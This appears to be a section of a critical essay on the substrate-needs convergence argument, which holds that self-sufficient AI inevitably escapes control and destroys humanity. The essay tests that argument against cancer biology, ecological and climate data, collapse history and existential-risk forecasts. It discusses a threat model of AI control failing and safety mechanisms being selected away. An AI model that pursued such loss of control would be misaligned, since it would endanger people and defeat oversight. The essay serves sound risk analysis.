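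The outcome fits step 5 much less well. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells and replaces many of them constantly, which gives selection an enormous number of chances. Yet most people live for decades without a dangerous cancer, and cancer causes only about one death in six worldwide. The body manages this without a detailed model of what each cell is doing. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills many of the abnormal cells that remain. These defenses don't have to be perfect. A mole, for example, is a small colony of cells that multiplied too much and then stopped.

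Petillo writes that an AI's control system would have to suppress harmful variants continuously and "without fail". Bodies constantly fail at this on a small scale and usually survive. He leaves open whether an AI's intelligence would make it better at suppressing its variants than a body is at suppressing cancer, or whether its scale and complexity would make it worse. He can reasonably leave this open in an argument for plausibility, but he would have to answer it to establish step 5.

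Ellen worries that control can't keep up as a system gains components. If that were true of every system, an elephant, which has dozens of times as many cells as a person, should have far more cancer. It doesn't seem to, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. Part of the explanation may be that elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying, while the human genome has one. In the terms of Petillo's formula, a has kept pace with b in elephants.

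Ellen has a good reply to this, which is that the immune system evolved because bodies that resist disease leave more descendants, whereas a safety mechanism inside an AI would protect humans, who are outside the system. If the mechanism slowed the growth of the machinery, he argues, selection would remove it, much as it would remove an immune system that attacked healthy gut bacteria. He adds that error correction removes the harmful variants it can detect, so the ones it can't detect remain.

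The second point also applies to bodies, since tumors evolve ways to hide from the immune system. The first is more important, and it is a reason to doubt that the body's success would carry over to an AI. However, it concerns whom the control system serves, not a limit on every type of system. The best defense against the cancer example therefore makes the argument specific to AI again, so accepting the parallel with human civilization does not help the defender.

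### "They all fail eventually"

A defender of the universal version could reply that every body eventually dies, and that the same is true of companies, empires, and perhaps every complex system.

However, these failures support step 5 only if they come from the process it describes. Most people die of something other than cancer, so the fact that everyone dies doesn't show that growth-seeking parts overwhelm every body. A rusted bridge and a town buried by a volcano have also failed, but neither is evidence for SNC.

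Whether control fails also depends on what counts as the system. Every body dies, but the cells in a living person descend from an unbroken line that goes back billions of years. Because each new body starts from a single cell, a parent's tumor normally dies with the parent. In the comments under Petillo's summary, a defender of SNC used Boeing to argue the opposite. Boeing tightened its controls after two Max airliners were lost, but a door later came off another one in flight. The defender granted that control works "usually, for most kinds of problems, most of the time" but denied that this is good enough for every circumstance. That is true, but air travel as a whole corrected itself at least well enough to continue after all three accidents.

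This helps the critic less than it might seem, because humanity, unlike a farming valley, has no neighbors to turn to. In that respect it is more like a single body than a line of descent. A self-sufficient AI that had spread everywhere would also have nobody outside it to repair the damage. The defender can fairly say that systems without backups are fragile, but fragility only makes catastrophe more likely, and the necessity form of the argument has to show that catastrophe is inevitable.

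### Life as a test case

Life on Earth is the largest and oldest complex system available for comparison. It fills the planet, as the machinery described by SNC would, and nobody has ever controlled it.

The closest thing to SNC in Earth's history is the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago. Microbes called cyanobacteria had evolved a form of photosynthesis that gives off oxygen as waste. It gave them plentiful energy, so they spread, and oxygen eventually built up in the air. As a side effect, their growth changed the chemistry of the whole planet and made most of its surface deadly to many of the organisms already living there, because oxygen was poisonous to them. The oxygen probably also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may have helped to cause a severe ice age.

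This case is evidence that SNC's basic mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't support SNC's conclusion, because life survived. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep sediment and animal intestines, and oxygen later made large, active animals possible. Petillo demands that skeptics explain why any refuge would last. These microbes have survived for more than two billion years because oxygen doesn't reach the places where they live. Humans couldn't survive in such places, so an AI version of the event could still be fatal to them. But that depends on what people need and what the machines would do, which the universal version of the argument leaves out.

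The event also provides no evidence about step 5. Cyanobacteria had no plan to protect their neighbors and no means of carrying one out, so their behavior can't show what the best possible control would achieve.

The paleontologist Peter Ward makes a much broader case for a self-destructive biosphere in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the figure in Greek myth who kills her own children. He was arguing against the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s and which holds that living things and their surroundings regulate each other in ways that keep the Earth habitable. Ward thinks that life tends to make the planet less habitable. His evidence includes the Great Oxidation Event, ice ages that he blames on organisms removing greenhouse gases from the air, and mass extinctions in which he thinks bacteria in stagnant seas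 released poisonous hydrogen sulfide. He also expects life to end itself in the distant future, as plants help draw down carbon dioxide until photosynthesis fails.

If Ward is right, his account strongly supports the universal version. But the causes of these catastrophes are disputed. Huge volcanic eruptions probably started the worst mass extinction, and the brightening of the Sun is an important cause of the future decline in carbon dioxide. Even on Ward's account, life has recovered from every disaster so far, and the final one is hundreds of millions of years away. SNC is about what happens within hundreds of years, so using "eventually" to cover both timescales makes the argument very loose.

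The critic doesn't need the Gaia hypothesis to be true, either. Life may have lasted through luck rather than good regulation. Shulman and Bostrom describe an observation selection effect in a paper on whether evolution shows that human-level AI is feasible. Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to survival. If life had destroyed itself on a million other planets, nobody would be there to report it, so Earth's long record is weak evidence that biospheres are generally safe.

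This weakens any confident claim that life is robust, but the claim that long-term survival is impossible still fails. A lottery winner can't infer from winning that the odds were good, only that winning was possible. Likewise, life on Earth shows that a planet-wide system full of competing, growth-seeking parts can last for billions of years, however unusual that may be.

Ward's remedy is another problem for anyone who cites him to support step 5. He thinks people could keep the Earth habitable for longer by deliberately managing it, so he regards intelligent control as the way to prevent life's self-destruction. A defender of the universal version can use his history of the biosphere but has to reject the conclusion he drew from it.

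## The evidence that civilization is destroying itself

The acceptance reply depends on the factual claim that civilization is destroying itself, and logic alone can't show whether that is true. Civilization could destroy itself slowly, by degrading the ecosystems that farms and cities depend on, or quickly, with a weapon or some other invention. Both dangers are real, but most of the evidence is about collapse, and people often cite it as if it were about extinction.

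### How scientists measure ecological damage

Petillo's remark about running into "planetary boundaries" refers to a framework that Johan Rockström and 28 other scholars proposed in 2009. They picked nine processes that help keep the Earth in roughly the state it has been in during the Holocene, the past 11,700 years, when people took up farming and built cities. For most of these processes, they chose a measurable quantity, called a control variable, and set a boundary at what they considered a safe distance from dangerous levels.

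The amount of carbon dioxide in the air is one control variable for climate change. It was about 280 parts per million before the industrial era, and the boundary is 350. The range from 350 to 450 is a "zone of increasing risk", and anything above 450 is a high-risk zone. The latest figure is 426, according to *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an account of the newest assessment in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling.

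The table below gives one measure for each process, with values from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025).

| Process and measure | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 450 | 423 | Yes |
| Living world: extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Yes |
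| Land: share of original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% | Yes |
| Fresh water: share of land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | Yes |
| Nutrients: nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 | Yes |
| Ocean acidity: aragonite saturation (lower is worse) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | Yes |
| New substances: share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | None set | Above zero | Yes |
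| Airborne particles: difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | No |
| Ozone layer: Dobson units (lower is worse) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | No |

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) still counts seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* adds that all seven are getting worse and that four (climate, the living world, nutrients and new substances) are in the high-risk zone.

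In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, Biermann and Kim (2020) review a decade of objections from the framework's many critics. Some earth scientists call the choice of boundaries and values arbitrary because land use, fresh water and biodiversity have shown little sign of a global threshold. The framework's founders themselves acknowledged that a "safe" distance from a threshold depends partly on how much risk a society will accept, and they chose the stricter number where the evidence was uncertain.

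Two rows of the table show how much these choices matter. The boundary for new substances is zero, so a single untested chemical is enough to cross it. The ocean boundary is a minimum saturation of aragonite, a mineral that many sea creatures build their shells from, and lower saturation makes shells harder to build. The ocean crossed this boundary in 2025 partly because researchers improved their estimate of preindustrial conditions and raised the boundary to match. Under the earlier boundary of about 2.75, the ocean would still have counted as safe. But the measurements don't depend on where researchers set the boundaries, and most of them are bad.

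The founders' defense of their framework is a bigger problem for the acceptance reply than the criticism is. In 2017 the ecologist José Montoya and colleagues attacked the framework for assuming that the planet has tipping points everywhere. Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) that a boundary isn't a tipping point, that they assume most of the nine processes have no global tipping point, and that they had never claimed the world has passed one. On their account, crossing seven boundaries increases seven kinds of risk without making collapse inevitable.

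The framework is even weaker evidence that humans will go extinct, because it measures how far the Earth has moved from Holocene conditions. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and spent most of that time outside the Holocene, including an ice age when the planet was about 6°C colder than in pre-industrial times. But they survived that ice age in small bands without crops. A badly damaged planet might be unable to feed eight billion people but still have places where some could survive.

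### The Limits to Growth

Planetary boundaries describe pressures, but they don't model how a society would respond to them. The best-known attempt to model this is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people.

*The Limits to Growth* uses a computer model, World3, to track population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, industry helps farmers grow more food, so more people survive, and the larger population demands more industrial output. As the most accessible resources run out, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting the rest and has less left to replace worn-out machinery. Eventually industrial output falls, then food production, then population. Because the effects arrive after long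 delays, growth continues well past the level the planet can support.

Skeptics replied that people would find more resources and use them more efficiently. *Ecological limits* recounts that the modelers then doubled the assumed stock of resources, and the simulated economy still collapsed, this time from the pollution that the extra growth produced. This is a good argument against removing one limit at a time. A defender of the universal version of SNC could welcome it, since fixing one problem lets growth continue until it causes another.

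However, the team ran other scenarios in which people deliberately stabilized population and industrial output while adopting cleaner technology, and there was no collapse in those runs. The purpose of the book was to persuade people to choose such a path.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with observed data on population, food, industry, pollution and other variables. The two that fit best were one that assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and one that assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In both, growth stops within a couple of decades of the study.

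In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters so its output matched the historical record more closely. The best-fitting version still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks higher and a few years later than in the original business-as-usual run. Its turning point comes in this decade or soon after.

These results are less alarming than the headlines suggest. The scenarios look much alike while everything is still growing and separate only around the peak, so a good fit so far is weak evidence about what comes afterwards. This is why Herrington could find two scenarios that fit well but end very differently. The model also treats the world as a single region and has no prices, so shortages in World3 don't encourage people to find substitutes as rising prices would. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Lethal Model 2* (1992)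 that technological progress would probably let growth continue, with resource limits slowing it only modestly.

If production peaks in the next few years, as the collapse scenarios project, those scenarios will deserve more confidence. But even in the original business-as-usual run, billions of people are still alive in 2100, so World3 doesn't support the claim that humanity will go extinct.

### The ozone layer and the warming forecast

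Overshoot is so dangerous in World3 because of delay. Ozone depletion posed the same kind of problem, because chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that caused it, stay in the atmosphere for decades. Sunlight high in the stratosphere breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased CFCs out.

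The Stockholm Resilience Centre reply cites ozone depletion as a boundary that humanity crossed in the late 1980s and later returned within. But ozone remains below its mid-twentieth-century level, a hole still opens over Antarctica each spring, and Down To Earth reports that recovery has slowed. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

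The treaty has also dealt with cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. Governments and scientists dealt with a planet-wide threat using the kind of control loop that SNC's defenders say will eventually fail.

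One such success doesn't prove much about harder cases. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.

Climate policy has been much less successful, but it has helped somewhat. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research project that follows national policies, expected existing policies to produce about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now puts projections from that time at 3 to 3.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP's latest annual assessment projects 2.8°C under current policies. The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets.

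The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Climate Action Tracker's old projection implied another 2.2°C from today's level, while UNEP's current one implies another 1.4°C, a large improvement in a decade. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

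Progress has been uneven, though. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the change in its projections to new methods. The figure did not fall in 2026, and the outlook based on pledges worsened from a range of 2.3 to 2.5°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) cites a co-author of the UNEP assessment, who attributes the worsening to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

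Emissions are growing more slowly, but they are not falling. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024. Even on the path with the lowest peak that UNEP considers possible, warming would pass 1.5°C and peak at about 1.7 or 1.8°C. To follow that path, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent by 2035, but they have pledged cuts of 11 to 15 percent.

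In his list of scientific doomsday warnings, WillPetillo calls climate change "probably mostly averted" thanks to moderate, scattered efforts. That is optimistic, given that projected warming is 2.8°C and rising. But the record doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is inevitable either, since those efforts did lower the projected temperature. Civilization has some control over its emissions but has been slow and reluctant to use it.

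Mainstream projections of 2.8°C of warming include deadly heat, lost coastlines and failed harvests, but not human extinction. This is only limited reassurance, because 2.8°C is a central estimate, so warming could be higher, and because the lack of extinction forecasts partly reflects a lack of research. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by the Cambridge societal collapse researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the worst cases, including warming above 3°C and the wars or famines it might set off.

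### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A slow ecological decline gives people decades to notice and respond, but a sufficiently bad invention might not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and they have no way to put a ball back once they draw it.

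His main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. Making a real bomb takes rare materials and an industrial effort that only governments have managed, but nobody could have known that before physicists worked out the details. If it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, all cities would soon have been destroyed, even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy one.

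Other black balls could cause catastrophe even without madmen. A weapon might give such an advantage to whoever struck first that two reasonable but frightened governments would each feel forced to attack. Or millions of people might each do a little damage for a small benefit, and the total could be catastrophic, as it would be if the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. This would be a deadlier form of the ecological problem.

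Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this phrase for a world that, like the present one, has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No authority can reliably make countries solve their shared problems. And people's motives vary so much that at least a few will act destructively even if they suffer greatly for it.

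Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is low enough that a person could accept his whole hypothesis and still expect civilization to recover. He defines it as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Their deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but would fall far short of extinction and might not even count as collapse.

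The word "unless" is also important, because Bostrom discusses several ways to leave the default condition and so doesn't hold that ruin is inevitable. He doesn't assert that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody can reasonably be confident it's false. That seems right, since nobody knows what is left in the urn, or whether protective inventions such as fast vaccines will arrive before the weapons they would have to stop. Engineered viruses are the most worrying candidate for a black ball, because biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and a virus can spread by itself.

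The hypothesis would do little to support SNC in any case, because a black ball could ruin civilization through one person's malice, without gradual selection for growth or a universal limit on control.

### A nuclear false alarm

Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous technology that people have invented so far, and they have nearly been used by mistake. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighter planes took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and decided after about six minutes that the alarm was false.

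*NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by government auditors, describes a false alarm that occurred when someone accidentally fed data from a simulated attack into the live warning computers. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site. Seven months after the first alarm, a faulty 46-cent computer chip set off new false alarms.

Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The operators had a second source of information, used it quickly, and fixed the specific fault that had misled them. But the fix didn't address the next kind of fault, much as Ellen would predict of any complicated control system. The checks would also have been less reliable in a political crisis, when a Soviet attack seemed likely and officers felt less able to wait. A near miss shows that an accident is possible but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its probability.

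A nuclear war could cause civilization to collapse. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. That would leave up to three billion alive, many of them in the southern hemisphere, and it is hard to see how such a war alone would kill them all.

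### What forecasters expect

The most systematic forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts, mostly on particular dangers such as nuclear war or AI. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, then read other teams' arguments. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Despite the organizers' hopes, the groups mostly did not converge.

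The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median estimates for the period up to 2100 were:

| Outcome and cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
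| Catastrophe from an engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' figures for single causes come from specialists in each subject. The rows don't add up to the totals, since medians generally don't.

Both groups considered extinction far less likely than catastrophe, and both rated AI the most likely single cause of extinction. The AI estimates can't support the acceptance reply, which depends on civilization ruining itself even without advanced AI. Excluding AI, the superforecasters' estimates for human-caused extinction come to less than 0.1 percent and the experts' to about 1.5 percent.

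Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives much higher numbers in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He adds 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other human causes. If these risks are independent, those other than AI add up to about 9 percent, and more than half of that comes from the last two categories, which are the vaguest.

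Ord also counts more than extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which includes an irreversible collapse and a permanent worldwide tyranny. He expects most ordinary collapses to be temporary, and an event that killed half of humanity wouldn't count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

A more recent survey covers only nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 4.5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. The experts also thought that six policies together, including better crisis communication between rival powers, would cut the risk by about half.

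Nobody can yet check forecasts about 2100, and people who choose to study catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is usually right to predict little change. The true risk could lie outside the range of both groups' estimates. But these are the best estimates available, and they suggest that civilization faces serious risks but will more likely than not survive this century.

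### How earlier societies collapsed

Forecasters have no earlier global collapse to learn from, but they can study many smaller ones. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), by Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others, applied survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, to several hundred premodern states. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then leveled off. Possible reasons include growing inequality, degraded land and institutions that extract more and more from the population.

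So states did seem to become more fragile with age, at least for a while. But the end of a state is often far less severe than a collapse. When one dynasty replaces another, the peasants may keep the same fields and pay the same taxes to new rulers.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp examines more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force and by controlling resources such as stored grain. He argues that elites in such societies compete for status and take a growing share of the wealth, which leaves the society corrupt, divided and weak. It then collapses under a drought, invasion or epidemic that a healthier society would have survived.

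Kemp thinks ordinary people often did well out of these collapses because they escaped taxes and forced labor. Skeletons suggest that people in much of western Europe grew taller after the Roman Empire fell. But he expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because Goliath is now global, has nuclear weapons, and rules people who mostly don't know how to grow their own food. He considers self-destruction the most likely outcome. This makes him one of the more serious supporters of the forecast form, but he doesn't support necessity. He recommends much more democratic decision-making and limits on wealth, and thinks people could still adopt both.

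Some of this conflicts with other historians' work. Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the end of Roman rule in the west made ordinary people much poorer. Good pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from their homes, and even the cattle got smaller. Skeletons are also hard to interpret. Survivors may have been taller because so many others had died, which left more land for each person.

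Kemp's argument that inequality caused societies to collapse also has a weakness. Almost every farming state was very unequal, including those that lasted a long time, so finding inequality before a collapse is unsurprising. Kemp needs to show that more unequal societies collapsed sooner, or that inequality rose before they collapsed. For many ancient societies, the records are too sparse to show either.

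Easter Island is a reason to be cautious about claims that past societies destroyed themselves by ruining their environment. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond presented it as the clearest case of a society that did this, by cutting down its trees. But in 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950, and found no sign of the population crash in the 1600s that Diamond's account depends on. The population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and disease killed or removed most of the islanders. People did strip the island of its forest, but they apparently found ways to keep feeding themselves.

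The archaeologist Joseph Tainter offers a more general explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, armies and irrigation works. The early additions help a lot and the later ones less, until people gain little from maintaining the system and let it break up into simpler units. He also argues that a modern country can hardly collapse alone, because a rival or an international lender would step in, so the next collapse would have to be global. If he is right, past collapses are a poor guide to how bad a modern one would be.

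None of the earlier collapses came close to killing every human, so the claim has no precedent. This can't show that extinction is impossible, because historians could hardly have recorded a collapse that killed everyone.

### Which strength the evidence supports

Strong evidence supports the tendency form, that civilization is on a bad course and needs to change it, as a claim about collapse. Seven planetary boundaries have been crossed and conditions are worsening on all of them, emissions remain near their record high, and several governments hold nuclear weapons whose use could starve most of humanity.

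The forecast form depends on the outcome and the period. Most of the estimates above stop at 2100, while SNC concerns hundreds of years. If the tournament's risks from nuclear weapons and engineered disease stayed at the same annual rate for 500 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 27 percent on the superforecasters' figures and 52 percent on the experts'. So a reader who trusts the experts can reasonably expect at least one such human-caused disaster even without AI. But the death of a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, and it might not cause collapse either. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and most of its kingdoms survived. Predicting collapse requires a further claim, such as Kemp's view that modern society is unusually brittle, which is plausible but unproven.

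Present evidence does not support the claim as a forecast of extinction. At a constant rate, a 50 percent chance of extinction within 500 years would require a risk of about 13 percent per century. The experts' estimate without AI is nearer to 2 percent. Ord's 9 percent comes closer, but it includes outcomes in which people survive. The danger may grow as technology improves, but a forecast that relies on this depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

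None of this evidence shows that catastrophe is inevitable, even if catastrophe means only collapse. The ozone treaty and the lower warming projections show people gaining control over damage that had been growing. These partial successes don't guarantee that civilization will survive, but a claim of inevitability needs a reason why nobody could extend them, and neither the ecological record nor past collapses provide one. Some World3 runs end in stability, Bostrom's hypothesis allows an exception, and Kemp, who expects the worst, still proposes reforms.

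## Whether dependence on nature and people restrains civilization but not AI

If civilization can avoid destroying itself, something must be able to hold back its growth. In Petillo's disanalogy reply, that restraint is people's dependence on the living world. He writes in *Lenses of Control* that the human substrate "creates a constant, implicit need to remain aligned to the natural world", and that AI has no such need because it is made of something else. In the comments under his earlier summary of SNC, he also wrote that people are as much a part of the natural ecosystem as ever, and that modern life only makes them seem separate.

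People obviously do need food, water and breathable air. But needing something doesn't guarantee looking after it. Smokers need their lungs.

### From damage to correction

For dependence to pull people back, four things have to happen in order:

1. People damage something in the living world.
2. The damage hurts the people who are causing it.
3. They notice the harm and work out where it came from.
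4. They change what they are doing, early enough for it to help.

A village that contaminates its only well goes through all four steps quickly. People fall ill within days, someone suspects the latrine, and the villagers move it.

Larger societies often fail to correct the harm they cause. One reason is delay, since much of the warming from today's carbon dioxide will affect people who aren't born yet. Another is distance. Someone who buys beef in Berlin doesn't see the forest that a rancher cleared in Brazil. Harm can also fall on others, as when a factory poisons a river that only the towns downstream drink from. The factory's owner may know about the harm and still have no selfish reason to stop.

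Dependence supplies only step 2, which gives people a motive. Steps 3 and 4 are the same loop of detecting, modeling and correcting that SNC's defenders think must eventually fail. This is awkward for Petillo, because if no system can have enough control, a stronger motive won't save humanity. But if people can control their effects well enough once they have a motive, an AI that cared about people might be able to as well, since caring is also a motive.

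### How Canada lost its cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland shows how the feedback can fail even when people depend heavily on what they are damaging. People had fished there for almost 500 years. In the 1950s and 1960s, foreign factory trawlers arrived and pushed the yearly catch of northern cod to about 800,000 tonnes, far more than the stock could sustain. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and excluded most foreign boats, but then its own trawler fleet expanded.

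The harm first reached inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast and complained during the 1980s that their catches were shrinking. The offshore trawlers were still doing well because they could find the remaining schools with sonar. Government scientists relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates to estimate how many fish were left, so their estimates were much too high.

By 1989 the scientists had realized their mistake and recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister was worried about jobs and set it at 235,000. In 1992, with the spawning stock down to around 1 percent of its earlier level, the government closed the fishery and put about 30,000 people out of work. It didn't end the moratorium until 2024. (Unusually cold water may have contributed to the collapse, but overfishing was a major cause.)

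Even perfect information might not have been enough to prevent overfishing. Suppose 100 identical boats fish the same stock. An extra tonne of fish earns a skipper $1,000 today but reduces the whole fleet's future catches by $3,000. The skipper's share of that loss is only $30, so taking the fish leaves him $970 better off. If one company owned all 100 boats, it would lose $2,000 by taking the same tonne, so it would leave the fish in the sea.

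Making one owner bear the whole loss doesn't always solve the problem, either. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of a slow-growing stock can sometimes make the most money by wiping it out. The owner depends on income, which can also come from other investments. If whales multiply by 3 percent a year and investments grow by 6 percent, an owner who cares only about profit may do best to kill the whales and invest the proceeds, as long as the last ones are cheap enough to catch.

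Newfoundland had alternatives too. The government paid unemployed fishermen, and many boats switched to crab and shrimp. This spared people a great deal of suffering, but it also shows that a society depends much less on any one part of nature than on nature as a whole. A rich society can use up one resource after another and suffer only moderate harm each time.

Christopher Costello and colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries in a 2008 paper in *Science* and found that those where fishermen held tradable shares of the catch were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. A share gives its holder a reason to care about future catches. But the system works because a government counts the fish and punishes cheats, so much of the restraint comes from institutions.

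### A brake that works without foresight

Dependence can also limit damage even when nobody notices or corrects it. If fish become so scarce that a trip no longer pays for its fuel, the boats stop going out, often before they have caught the last fish. If a civilization ruined its farmland and most of its people died, the survivors would have too few workers and machines to keep doing damage at the old rate.

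This restraint can't prevent a collapse, because it takes effect only when civilization collapses. But it does make extinction less likely, and the contrast with AI is much stronger there. The self-sufficient machinery in SNC would keep running its mines and factories after the last human had died. Petillo's reply explains why AI would be deadlier than civilization more convincingly than it explains why civilization is safe.

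Dependence on nature and people limits the harm civilization can do only if the damage stops when people stop causing it. An engineered virus can keep spreading without a functioning economy, and smoke from a nuclear war would keep blocking sunlight after the governments that fought it had fallen.

### How strong the restraint would have to be

The two replies to the critics are in tension. The more strongly dependence restrains people, the less reason there is to accept that civilization is doomed. But if dependence restrains people only weakly, the lack of it can explain little about AI.

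Suppose a system needs 10 units of restraint to avoid ruining the planet, and an AI could match every human restraint except dependence on nature.

| Case | Restraint from dependence | Other restraints, such as law and foresight | Civilization's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12, survives | 3, fails |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12, survives | 10, survives |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5, fails | 3, fails |

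Petillo's argument requires something like case A. In case C, the acceptance reply is true, but AI would fail even if it depended on nature as much as people do, so the difference in substrate explains little. In case B, both replies are wrong.

The cod fishery and the slow response to climate change suggest that dependence alone is a fairly weak protection against collapse, which counts against case A. Dependence might protect much better against extinction, so one could consistently believe that case C describes the risk of collapse while case A describes the risk of extinction. This seems the most defensible way to combine the two replies, but it gives up the full parallel between civilization and AI, because civilization then faces a milder outcome than AI would cause.

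Petillo's comments don't make clear which case he has in mind. He wrote that people are following short-term incentives at the expense of long-term ones, and that it is an open question which will prevail. He also wrote that people could stop at any time if they really wanted to. But choice is a different restraint from dependence, and he would need to explain why an AI couldn't choose to stop as well.

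A commenter similarly told Petillo that the contrast works only if human dependence is stronger than the forces pushing people toward destruction, and an AI's values and security systems are weaker than the forces pushing on it. The commenter found neither claim obvious. Petillo agreed that the relative strengths are a crux, but added that SNC could be true even if people destroyed themselves first. It would just be irrelevant then, much as global warming won't prevent the Sun from exploding. That is correct for a version of SNC that applies only to AI, but the universal version still needs an explanation of why its limit on control would spare anyone.

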